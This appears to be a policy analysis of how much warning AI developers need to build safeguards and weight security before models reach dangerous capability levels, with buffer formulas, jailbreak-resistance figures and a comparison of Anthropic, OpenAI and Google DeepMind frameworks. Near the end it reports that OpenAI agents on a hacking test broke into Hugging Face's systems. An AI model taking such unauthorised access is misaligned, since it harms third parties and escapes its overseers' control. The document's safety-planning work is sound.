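Only the last three weeks of the hypothetical developer's work on safeguards depend on the final model. If the developer did everything else in advance, it could safely release a dangerous model three weeks after training ended. An earlier alert would not shorten those three weeks.

### Dated cases

| Project | Start | End | What the developer delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
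| Anthropic's constitutional classifiers | Unknown; first paper in January 2025 | May 2025 | Automatic blocking of help with biological weapons |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment safeguards as a whole | Soon after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 | May 2025 | The classifiers, plus offline monitoring, rewards for reported jailbreaks, vetting of trusted users and plans for fast repairs |
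| OpenAI's biology safeguards | Unknown; early versions running by 18 June 2025 | July 2025 | Refusal training, automatic blocking and human review, in time for its first model treated as "High" risk in biology |
| Safeguards on two leading systems tested by AISI | Unknown | Systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025 | An increase in the time an expert needed to break them, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
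| Anthropic's ASL-3 security | September 2023 or earlier | May 2025 | More than 100 new security controls |

Anthropic made its decision before it had a model that needed the safeguards, because it wanted them in place early and expected to need practice with them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the danger level, but it did better than earlier models on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to that level soon. This worked like an alert, although the company didn't describe it as one.

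The next flagship, Claude Opus 4, did so much better that Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had reached the danger level. The safeguards went live with it in May. If Anthropic had waited for the Opus 4 results before starting work on the safeguards, it would have had to delay the release for months or launch with weaker protection.

However, work on the classifiers was well under way before the decision. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al.) described them in January 2025, after invited testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, so the research must have begun in 2024 or earlier. A company that started with no classifiers in February would probably not have finished by May.

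OpenAI's case gives even less information about how long safeguards take to build. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. About four weeks later, it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High". But it had already put early versions of the safeguards on less capable models such as o3, and it didn't say when that work had started. Google DeepMind hasn't published a start date for its Deep Think safeguards either.

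AISI tested the strength of safeguards against biological misuse by measuring how long they took to break on two AI systems released six months apart. It got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. The second system's safeguards took an expert over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. We can't infer from the six-month gap how long the safeguards took to build, because AISI named neither system and gave no dates for the work. But the result shows that the best safeguards against biological misuse improved a great deal in a short time.

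AISI attributes such improvements mainly to the effort that companies put into their safeguards. In data from a public hacking contest, it found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks. Developers therefore can't assume that their next model will be harder to misuse, and need to allow time to strengthen its safeguards.

### Stronger safeguards take longer to test

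As safeguards improve, red teams need more time to find the remaining weaknesses. In Anthropic's public challenge, contestants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four managed all eight. Those four averaged about 50 hours each, and the fastest took about 33. A red team that stopped after three eight-hour days might have concluded that the system had no universal jailbreak.

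Training a classifier takes very little of the total time. In the retraining experiment, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, although deploying it could take days more. Anthropic can often fix a weakness in 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers. If an attack exposes a fundamental flaw, it may need a new kind of defence, which it expects to take weeks or months.

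A developer that can make repairs quickly can launch with some weaknesses still undiscovered. Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10–20% of days. If each one takes five days to find and fix, the 10% figure allows one new jailbreak every 50 days. The estimate excludes any jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. Repairs also work only on models that the developer runs itself, not on copies that others run from published or stolen weights.

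### When the safeguards count as finished

Anthropic's policy required safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse. The company took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and explicitly rejected requiring 100 per cent effectiveness. OpenAI's head of safety sounded stricter in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), saying the company needed "near perfection", with human monitors able to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed.

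If safeguards had to leave no universal jailbreaks, a reading that Anthropic rejected, no developer would have finished building them, since AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. In three months, Anthropic made such jailbreaks rare and hard to find. A developer with a higher standard would need longer.

Anthropic's reading is reasonable, because a developer facing a rule that no safeguard can satisfy would have to stop or ignore the rule. But developers interpret their own standards, often with a launch date approaching. A company running late can finish on time by weakening the requirements for its safety case, and its short engineering time will then look like a success.

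Work on safeguards continues after launch. Anthropic committed to reviewing its case for the safeguards at least once a year, and to correcting any serious change in the assumptions behind it within 30 days. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* presented a new version of the classifiers the year after Anthropic introduced them. Some of the staff who built the first safeguards may therefore still be maintaining them when a model reaches the next alert threshold.

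### What speeds the work up

Safeguards that are already running save the most time. OpenAI used its experience with o3 and other models to improve its detection systems and fix problems in human review of flagged conversations. A developer with working safeguards mainly has to adapt them and run the final tests. However, it has to pay for extra computing and accept some wrongful refusals on models that may not be dangerous.

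Safeguards are also faster to build when their scope is narrow. Anthropic wanted protection against CBRN weapons in general, but its first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological ones. It also let vetted organisations apply for exemptions, so some legitimate researchers could keep working even if the classifiers blocked too much. Anthropic therefore didn't have to solve that problem completely before launch. However, a narrow safeguard leaves other dangers unaddressed until later.

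Developers can gather training data faster by having language models write the examples. When someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can have a model produce many variations of it and train the classifiers on them. Experts still have to decide what counts as harmful and check that the examples are realistic.

### What slows it down

Few people understand both biological weapons and how to attack a language model. OpenAI found that most expert red-teamers may not be able to judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and that most biologists have little experience getting around a model's safeguards. It put the two groups together in teams for its most sophisticated tests. A company can buy more computing power within days, but it can't train more of these specialists by the next launch. If several developers respond to alerts at the same time, they may also compete for the same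 people.

A new kind of risk adds work even for a developer with good safeguards. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, partly because some safeguards work against only one type of misuse. It also suggested that a subject with many harmless uses may be harder to protect without hindering legitimate users. People who defend networks, for example, need many of the same skills as attackers. A developer that already has biology safeguards can reuse its software and review process to guard against cyber attacks, but it needs a new threat model, policy and training data.

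Each additional way of selling the model also needs safeguards. Anthropic's standard covers versions that run on other companies' systems, where some of its monitoring and repair tools have to work differently.

Deciding whether the safeguards are necessary also takes time. Anthropic noted that the closer a model comes to the danger level, the longer it takes to determine whether it has reached that level. The company was still evaluating Opus 4 when it switched on the safeguards. A developer that waits for a definite result before it starts building may use up much of its lead time on the assessment.

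### Security takes longer

Anthropic was already preparing ASL-3 security when it published its first policy in September 2023, and it announced in May 2025 that the security was in place. Outsiders don't know how many people worked on it during those 20 months, or when each part was ready.

Under the new security controls, an employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about two days. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about six months, giving the company far more time to notice. When Opus 4 was released, these limits were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to tighten them.

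The company also needed enough security staff. Under its standard, it expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security, and it had reached 5.2 per cent by May 2025. Outside auditors had examined an early design and suggested important changes, which presumably meant further work.

ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and employees without access to the systems that run the weights. Anthropic didn't design it to stop states that specifically target the company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop such attackers.

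| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud services and commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Good industry practice throughout the organisation |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two independent layers of security and tightly restricted access to the weights |
| 4 | Leading state-backed hackers in their standard operations | Four independent layers, with critical protections built into hardware |
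| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Eight independent layers, with weights kept off outside networks except when in production use |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve security level 5. A developer would have to rethink how it builds data centres and sharply limit how anyone can use the weights, and RAND warned that some of this work might take years. Running a model for customers at level 5 would require further research, including developing specialised security devices. Even level 4 depended on confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. That technology wasn't ready for this purpose in mid-2024.

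*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the summary of a forum talk, gives one commentator's rough estimate that the research and development needed for level 5 security would take up to five years. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps working on parts of level 4.

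### Why security can't wait for an alert

If level 5 really takes five years, no practical alert could come early enough. Five years is almost 13 doublings at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI measured for cyber tasks. If the danger level is set at tasks that take an expert eight hours, the alert would have to go off when models could complete only tasks that take an expert about four seconds, so almost any useful model would trigger it.

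Security also has the earlier deadline, since it has to be in place before training produces a dangerous model. If the developer needs a different kind of data centre, assigning more programmers won't speed up construction much.

RAND generally advises organisations to have one security level working well before they invest in the next. But an organisation that needs to move up several levels within a few years may have to identify the slowest measures at the higher levels and start on them immediately. A developer could do this by using long-range forecasts to decide on buildings and hardware, and reserving alerts for quicker changes, such as tighter access rules and more monitoring.

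Starting early could also waste a lot of money, because a developer that builds a special data centre now might choose the wrong protections. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states when they made a target their top priority.

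If an alert goes off before the slower safeguards are finished, the developer can still cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen, while others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. Restricting access would do little against an attacker who gets in through a flaw in the software or hardware. To remove that risk, the developer would have to postpone training the next model.

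## How far below the danger level an alert must sit

A developer can calculate where to put its alert if it knows how fast its models improve, how often it tests them and how long its safeguards take to build. It starts at the danger level and works backwards. It subtracts the capability that models will gain while it waits for the next test, studies the results and builds the safeguards, and then a margin in case the test scores are too low:

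safety buffer = speed × (testing interval + analysis time + engineering time) + error margin

The formula is an illustration, not a rule that any developer has published. It assumes the worst timing, in which a model crosses the alert threshold the day after a test and nobody notices until the next one. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, gives similar reasons for a buffer: testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and the developer may need months of warning.

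The hypothetical developer in earlier sections put its alert at 60, with the danger level at 80 and models gaining 5 points a month. Its 20-point buffer covered four months of engineering but not the three months between tests. The formula gives a buffer of 5 × (3 + 4) = 35 points, so the alert should be at 45. The model that scored 44 on 1 January would then set off the alert in April instead of July. Safeguards would be ready on 1 August, six days before the model became dangerous. To also allow a month for analysis and 20 points for test error, the developer would have to put the alert at 20.

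### The same sum in a stockroom

Shops face a similar problem when they set a reorder point, the stock level at which they order more. Suppose a shop sells 20 bags of flour a day, counts its stock every seven days, takes a day to place an order and waits five days for delivery. It should reorder at 20 × (7 + 1 + 5) = 260 bags, plus some spare bags in case of a miscount or a busy week. The delivery time corresponds to engineering time, and the spare bags to the error margin.

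A shop deciding when to reorder flour has an easier task than an AI developer setting an alert threshold, because the shop has reordered many times and knows how much its sales vary. The developer passes each danger level only once. The shop also loses only a few sales if it runs out.

Sales reduce the shop's stock by a similar amount each day, whereas some AI abilities grow by doubling. For these, the developer divides instead of subtracting:

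alert threshold = danger level ÷ 2^(months to cover ÷ doubling time) ÷ error factor

An alert must leave enough months to cover the testing interval, analysis time and engineering time combined. An error factor of two means a model's true ability could be twice what the test shows.

### Google DeepMind's sixfold rule

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set both the testing interval and the buffer between the alert and the critical capability level at a sixfold increase in effective compute. A model just short of the alert at one test could therefore reach the critical level by the next, leaving no guaranteed time to build safeguards.

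The usual lead time would have been longer, by an amount that depends on how fast effective compute grows. The framework gave no growth rate, so the table assumes two, 15-fold and 30-fold a year. Effective compute would grow 15-fold in a year if, for instance, a developer used five times as much computing power and found methods that made it three times as effective. The developer in the table needs seven months, one for analysis and six for engineering.

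| | Growth of 15 times a year | Growth of 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a sixfold increase | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |
| Guaranteed lead time | None | None |
| Average lead time | 4.0 months | 3.2 months |
| Chance of at least seven months' lead time | 12% | None |
| Buffer that would guarantee seven months | 29 times | 44 times |

The averages assume that a model is equally likely to cross the alert threshold at any point between two tests. Even at the slower rate, the developer would usually finish its safeguards late. To be sure of finishing on time, it would need a buffer five to seven times as large as Google DeepMind's.

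The three-month rule for fine-tuning had the same flaw, because the buffer was also three months. Google DeepMind could have done better by running the full set of tests on its newest models every three months, regardless of what had made them stronger. With the sixfold buffer, that would have guaranteed about five months to build safeguards at the slower growth rate and three at the faster one.

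Anthropic's 2023 combination of a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval left a guaranteed margin of 1.5-fold, or about eight weeks at 15-fold annual growth and six weeks at 30-fold.

Both companies could accept so little lead time because they planned to pause, or take similar steps, if safeguards weren't ready. The buffer only had to be large enough for a test to happen before a model reached the danger level. Google DeepMind has since dropped that plan, so it now depends much more on having enough lead time.

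### An alert for 40-hour hacking tasks

A developer might set its danger level at hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. If it tests every three months, needs a month to analyse the results and takes six months to build safeguards, its buffer has to cover ten months. The danger level is invented, but a month for the assessment is realistic, because METR designed its 2024 test protocol so that a small team could complete it in around a month with a few million dollars.

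For the speed of progress, the developer can use AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, which were 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

| Case | Months to cover | Alert if ability doubles every 4.7 months | Alert if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 9.2 hours | 16.8 hours |
| Twofold test error | 10 | 4.6 hours | 8.4 hours |
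| Tests every month | 8 | 12.3 hours | 20.0 hours |
| Engineering in two months | 6 | 16.5 hours | 23.8 hours |
| Monthly tests and two-month engineering | 4 | 22.2 hours | 28.3 hours |

In the starting case, ability grows by a factor of 4.4 in ten months at the faster speed. Dividing 40 hours by 4.4 puts the alert at about nine hours. At the slower speed, ability grows by a factor of 2.4, which puts the alert at about 17 hours.

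AISI replaced the slower estimate with the faster one after only three months. A developer that had set its alert at 17 hours in November would have expected ten months between the alert and the danger level, but at the faster speed it would have had less than six. If it then waited three months for the next test and spent a month on analysis, it could have had less than two months left for engineering work that takes six.

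If the developer made the opposite mistake and set the alert at nine hours when ability was doubling every eight months, it would finish the safeguards at least seven months early. It would have spent money sooner than necessary, but no dangerous model would have gone without safeguards. So when two estimates of speed are plausible, the developer should use the faster one. Even the faster estimate may be too slow, given AISI's results since February.

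The developer also has to define the danger level and the speed in the same terms. AISI's 4.7-month estimate is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If an attacker needs to succeed only once in ten attempts, a model becomes dangerous well before it can complete 40-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

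A higher alert is also harder to test. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, so a developer could just about use the set to test an alert at nine hours, but not one at 17. A developer that speeds up its engineering can therefore set a higher alert only if it also has longer tasks.

### How much to allow for test error

Allowing for a twofold error halves the alert threshold, but real errors can be larger. In AISI's experiments, a higher token limit raised the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14. Tested with the lower limit, those models would not have set off the alert at nine hours, even though they were well past it with the higher limit. A developer would do better to raise the limit than to keep the lower one and allow for a sevenfold error, which would put the alert at about 80 minutes.

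METR (2024) tried to measure how much of a model's ability testers might miss. On 195 tasks, the untuned version of GPT-4 succeeded about 5 per cent of the time, and a version that OpenAI had trained further about 30 per cent. METR's own prompts, tools and extra computing raised this to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. On these figures, a developer that tests a half-finished model needs a much larger margin than one that tests a model already trained to carry out tasks.

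METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to greatly improve a model that has had competent further training. That conclusion may not apply to newer models. In METR's tests, performance stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, while the newer models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to calculate the margin. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect, and take the highest level at which a model passes as the estimate of how dangerous it is. The estimate can be too low, because a model may fail a test that it has the ability to pass. How often the tests catch an ability that is really there depends on their sensitivity, *r*. If *r* is constant, the chance of noticing a model that has gone a distance *x* past the alert is

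1 − e^(−*rx*)

If *x* is measured in doublings of task length and *r* is 3, the tests have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a model one doubling past the alert. The next table applies the paper's formula to the 40-hour example, with invented sensitivities and a doubling time of 4.7 months.

| Sensitivity per doubling | Doublings past the alert before a 95% chance of detection | Error factor | Alert threshold |
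|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 hours |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 hours |
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 1.1 hours |

Better tests can therefore save a developer as much time as faster engineering. Raising test sensitivity from 1 to 3 removes two doublings, or more than nine months, from the margin. Tests just above the alert matter most, because they determine how soon the developer notices that a model has passed it. Bova and colleagues advise developers building a set of tests to divide their money between tests near the current best models and harder tests for more severe dangers, which limit how long a dangerous model can go unnoticed.

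The formula gives the chance of a missed alarm but not of a false one, because it assumes that a model always fails tests above its true level.

How a developer combines its test results also affects the margin. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated tests every three months from 2025 to 2030, with the danger threshold set at tasks that take people about two weeks. He assumed that a task twice as long costs twice as much to run, and that testers who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first. When he gave models a weighted score for the tasks they solved, budget cuts delayed detection and sometimes prevented it. When he instead estimated the time horizon by fitting a curve to success rates at different task lengths, budget cuts caused no such delay. This method had an advantage in the simulation because the simulated models' success rates followed the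 same kind of curve. Real models' success rates are less regular, but a developer can adopt the method cheaply if it already records how long its tasks take people.

METR's protocol has a rule for random error. If a developer needs to be 95 per cent confident that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer should repeat the tests until the result is clear or treat the model as above the threshold. The rule does not correct for tests that consistently underestimate the model's capabilities.

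### Early alerts and false alarms

Every addition to the error margin makes a late alert less likely and unnecessary work more likely. Stock managers have a standard way to make this trade-off. They compare the cost of holding too much with the cost of running out, and accept a chance of running out equal to

cost of being early ÷ (cost of being early + cost of being late)

The developer should accept a 10 per cent chance of being late if a month without safeguards is nine times as harmful as a month of unneeded ones, but only a 1 per cent chance if it is 99 times as harmful.

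Suppose the test error in the 40-hour example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer that accepts a 10 per cent chance of being late would set the alert at 3.8 hours, and one that accepts a 1 per cent chance would set it at 1.8 hours. With the lower alert, the developer starts about five months sooner. During those months it pays for reviewers and computing, and its safeguards may block some legitimate security work.

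An alert at 1.8 hours would be of little use today because nearly every new flagship model would trigger it. The best models already reach about two hours under AISI's lower token limit. The developer would then have to keep safeguards running all the time or learn to ignore the alert. Permanent safeguards are reasonable for a severe danger, but a developer that has chosen them no longer needs the alert to decide when to start.

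METR's protocol has the same difficulty. It measures how long a task a model can carry out by itself, and it offers a single "very conservative" limit of one hour. METR thought a model scoring below that limit was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in effective compute. Such a low limit can help rule out danger in a weak model, but it can't show when a strong model will become dangerous.

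Other proposals measure the gap in risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that a company set the threshold for one level of safeguards two orders of magnitude below the threshold for the next. To convert this hundredfold gap into time, a company would need a separate estimate of how fast risk grows. If risk doubled every 4.7 months, the gap would last about 31 months, but AISI's figure is for the length of tasks, and risk could grow much faster or slower.

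### When progress comes in jumps

The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly between tests. But a developer often has nothing new to test until it finishes its next model, which may be much stronger. The developer then has to replace the formula's figure for growth between tests with the largest jump in ability it expects from one model to the next.

If a new model might handle tasks four times as long as the last one could, the buffer in the 40-hour example has to cover a factor of four for the jump and 2.8 for the seven months of analysis and engineering. This lowers the alert from about nine hours to 3.6. The developer has to guess the size of the jump, which has no obvious upper limit, and a single surprising release can prove the guess too low. Google DeepMind's current rules have this problem because they tie full assessments to releases. The company can move an alert when progress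 outruns the buffer, but it may not find out that this has happened until it has the model that made the jump.

Progress can also speed up after the alert. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, who co-led METR, argued that once models can substantially accelerate AI research, they may reach other dangerous levels very quickly. An alert for hacking or biology that left ten months to build safeguards at the old speed might then leave only a few. To allow for this, a developer could lower its other alert thresholds when an alert for AI research goes off.

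A sudden jump in an ability can be worse than a fast trend because the developer may see no weaker form of the ability beforehand. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says a key premise of many safety cases is that evaluators will see early versions of an ability before the dangerous one. If that premise is false, no buffer between the alert threshold and the danger level is large enough.

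### Dangers that have no scale

The 40-hour example works because AISI can measure hacking tasks in hours. Biological risk has no comparable scale. A developer can count correct answers about virology, but 10 more points near the bottom of the test may not represent the same gain in capability as 10 more near the top. Barnes considered the lack of a good scale the biggest obstacle to measuring buffers. A useful scale has to extend as far as the danger level, and each step has to represent the same increase in capability.

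METR acknowledged that even task length, measured by the hours a person needs, is not a great guide to how hard a task is for a model or how much it adds to the risk. METR also hadn't shown that its score rises smoothly with effective compute.

Barnes described two ways to place an alert. A developer can define the danger level and work down from it, as the formula does, or it can set the alert at the hardest test that a model would surely pass before becoming dangerous. The second method suits biology better because it needs no scale or estimate of speed. As the developer learns more, it can switch to a harder test and get fewer false alarms. But passing the test doesn't show whether the danger is two months or two years away.

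She also suggested making the dangerous task easier and using the easier version as the alert. Testers could give the model hints, break the task into steps or give it an enormous amount of computing power. For a biological alert, an expert might supply the two or three steps that the model always gets wrong. If the model then succeeds, the developer knows which abilities are still missing and can watch for them in later models. The developer would have to follow several generations of models to learn how much time usually passes before they succeed without the help.

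### Ways to manage with a smaller buffer

Testing more often is the simplest improvement to the formula, but the benefit is limited. In the 40-hour example at the faster speed, monthly tests raise the alert from about nine hours to 12. Even continuous testing would raise it only to 14, because the developer would still need seven months for analysis and engineering. Monthly tests would also be hard to manage if each full round took a month. METR hoped researchers would find cheaper tests with a known relationship to the full set, so developers could save the expensive ones for the most important decisions.

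Building safeguards in advance helps more. A developer that keeps most of its safeguards ready, cutting its engineering time from six months to two, can raise the alert threshold from about nine hours to 16.5. It could get most of this benefit at lower cost with two alerts.

| Alert | Threshold | Work it starts | Months to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9.2 hours | Four months of preparation that doesn't affect customers, such as threat models, training data and classifiers | 10 |
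| Late | 16.5 hours | Two months of costly or disruptive work, such as more reviewers and blocking on live traffic | 6 |

If progress continues at the expected speed, the developer finishes the preparation just as the late alert triggers the remaining work, even if the tests fall at the worst possible times. If the early alert was false, the developer has wasted four months of preparation but hasn't restricted any customers. The arrangement fails if one new model crosses both alert thresholds at once.

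Published schemes contain parts of this idea. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed testers to start with a simple multiple-choice test and run more thorough ones only if a model did well. Under METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the best, a fuller set of measures takes effect when a model exceeds the early benchmark scores. The template also calls for forecasts of how much training compute a model would need to exceed those scores, which would help a company judge how soon it will need the measures.

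METR's 2024 protocol recommended a different response to a first alert. In many cases, it said, the developer should pause and develop better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. This makes sense when the first test is crude and the developer is in a position to pause. But METR warned that developers might face intense pressure to design the new tests so that their model passes. It wanted independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine the new tests. If the developer doesn't pause, every month it spends on new tests also leaves less time to build safeguards.

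The last option is to hold back the release until the safeguards are ready. The buffer then doesn't need to cover the engineering time for deployment safeguards. The developer gives up months of sales, and may be tempted to cut the work short if a competitor releases a similar model. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to reduce that temptation by committing to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Thieves could still steal the weights, so the buffer has to cover any unfinished security work.

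## How other developers and the EU build in a margin

Google DeepMind sets an alert below each of its danger levels. Anthropic did the same in 2023 but dropped its fixed buffer a year later. OpenAI's main rule is to add safeguards once it can't rule out that a model has reached the danger level itself. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to quantify a safety margin.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

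Anthropic's 2023 policy combined a sixfold buffer with tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. On their own, those two rules guaranteed only six to eight weeks of lead time. But Anthropic also promised to test every three months. If those tests covered its newest model, they guaranteed much more time, because effective compute only about doubles in three months at the growth rates used in the previous section.

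| | Growth of 15 times a year | Growth of 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cross the sixfold buffer | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |
| Guaranteed lead time, tests at every fourfold increase only | 1.8 months | 1.4 months |
| Guaranteed lead time, tests every three months as well | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Guaranteed lead time, tests every six months instead of three | 1.9 months | 1.4 months |

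Three to five months would have been about enough time for Anthropic to build its 2025 deployment safeguards, given the classifiers it already had. The security upgrade took much longer, at least 20 months.

The buffer also had a use after release. If Anthropic discovered that a model already on sale could pass the tests, it would stop taking new customers for it and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the buffer would let it avoid withdrawing the model in most cases.

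All of this depended on the tests being set a sixfold increase below the danger level. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that distance, and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but the guarantee in that domain was weaker than the policy implied.

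In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, saying that the science of testing was too immature to specify the buffer's size precisely. It also extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent rounds of testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. The longer interval is reasonable if better tests reduce the error margin by more than the extra time adds to the buffer. Anthropic didn't publish figures that would show whether they did.

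### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

The 2024 version required Anthropic to act whenever its staff couldn't make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the danger level, instead of when a model reached a preset test score. Staff couldn't make that case for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so Anthropic launched the model with stronger safeguards, although nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

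The margin under this rule is as wide as the developer's uncertainty. Suppose the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, whose danger level is a score of 80, knows that its tests can be wrong by 10 points. It can't rule out the danger once a model scores 70, so it has to act then. If the tests can be wrong by 20 points, it has to act at 60. Less accurate tests therefore lead to earlier action, as they should, whereas a fixed alert threshold stays the same however inaccurate the tests are.

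The rule covers the error margin in the buffer formula, but not the months of testing, analysis and engineering. For Opus 4, it only required Anthropic to switch on safeguards that the company had decided three months earlier to build.

The rule also works badly when uncertainty never goes away. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its danger level for automated AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic could act without first settling the question because it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the level.

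Anthropic kept something closer to an alert for one ability, autonomy. In 2024 it turned its old danger level for autonomy into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations, but would not need to strengthen safeguards immediately.

### What version 3.0 kept

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that unconditional pledge on 24 February. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

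Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that pass its threshold for automated AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will wait until it matches them. In the more likely case of a close race with at least one careless competitor, it has no obligation to wait, although it says it would strongly consider a pause.

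The policy kept its danger levels and Anthropic's existing safeguards. The company promises to maintain or improve its protection against known types of chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

For more advanced weapons, Anthropic's own plan falls short of what it recommends to the industry. It recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones and will cover a wider range of uses. A developer needs little lead time if it doesn't have to build much, but this is reassuring only if the existing protections are good enough.

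The threshold for automated AI research shows why an earlier alert would help. Anthropic will consider it reached if AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Its example of doubling is a rise in effective scale from 9-fold a year to 81-fold. Models would then cross a sixfold buffer in about five months instead of ten, so a developer that waited for this threshold before starting on safeguards would have half as long to build them. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, but it hasn't set any.

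### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's first framework graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. As METR recorded in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. OpenAI hoped that tracking models as they moved up the grades would help it prepare early for growing threats.

OpenAI reduced the grades to two, High and Critical, in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

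OpenAI gets some early warning by treating models as High before it is certain they have reached that level. After a sharp rise in its models' hacking scores in late 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's High threshold can also serve as an alert for its Critical threshold, but only if OpenAI uses the time between them to prepare. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

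OpenAI also changed what Critical means. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. By 2026, it was enough to do this in many well-protected critical systems. The new definition is easier to meet, so the strictest safeguards apply sooner.

### Astra as a test of lead time

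In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. Astra, an upcoming model, was not involved.

A few weeks later, Astra also triggered an alert. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that staff had concluded the night before that they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The evidence was only a few days old. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

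| Date | What OpenAI did | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Couldn't rule out Critical; paused work that fell short of the new requirements | 0 |
| 18 August | Still had many tasks paused and its largest planned training run on hold | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | 21 |
| 1 September | Confirmed Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release | 25 |
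| 3 September | Began a limited rollout | 27 |

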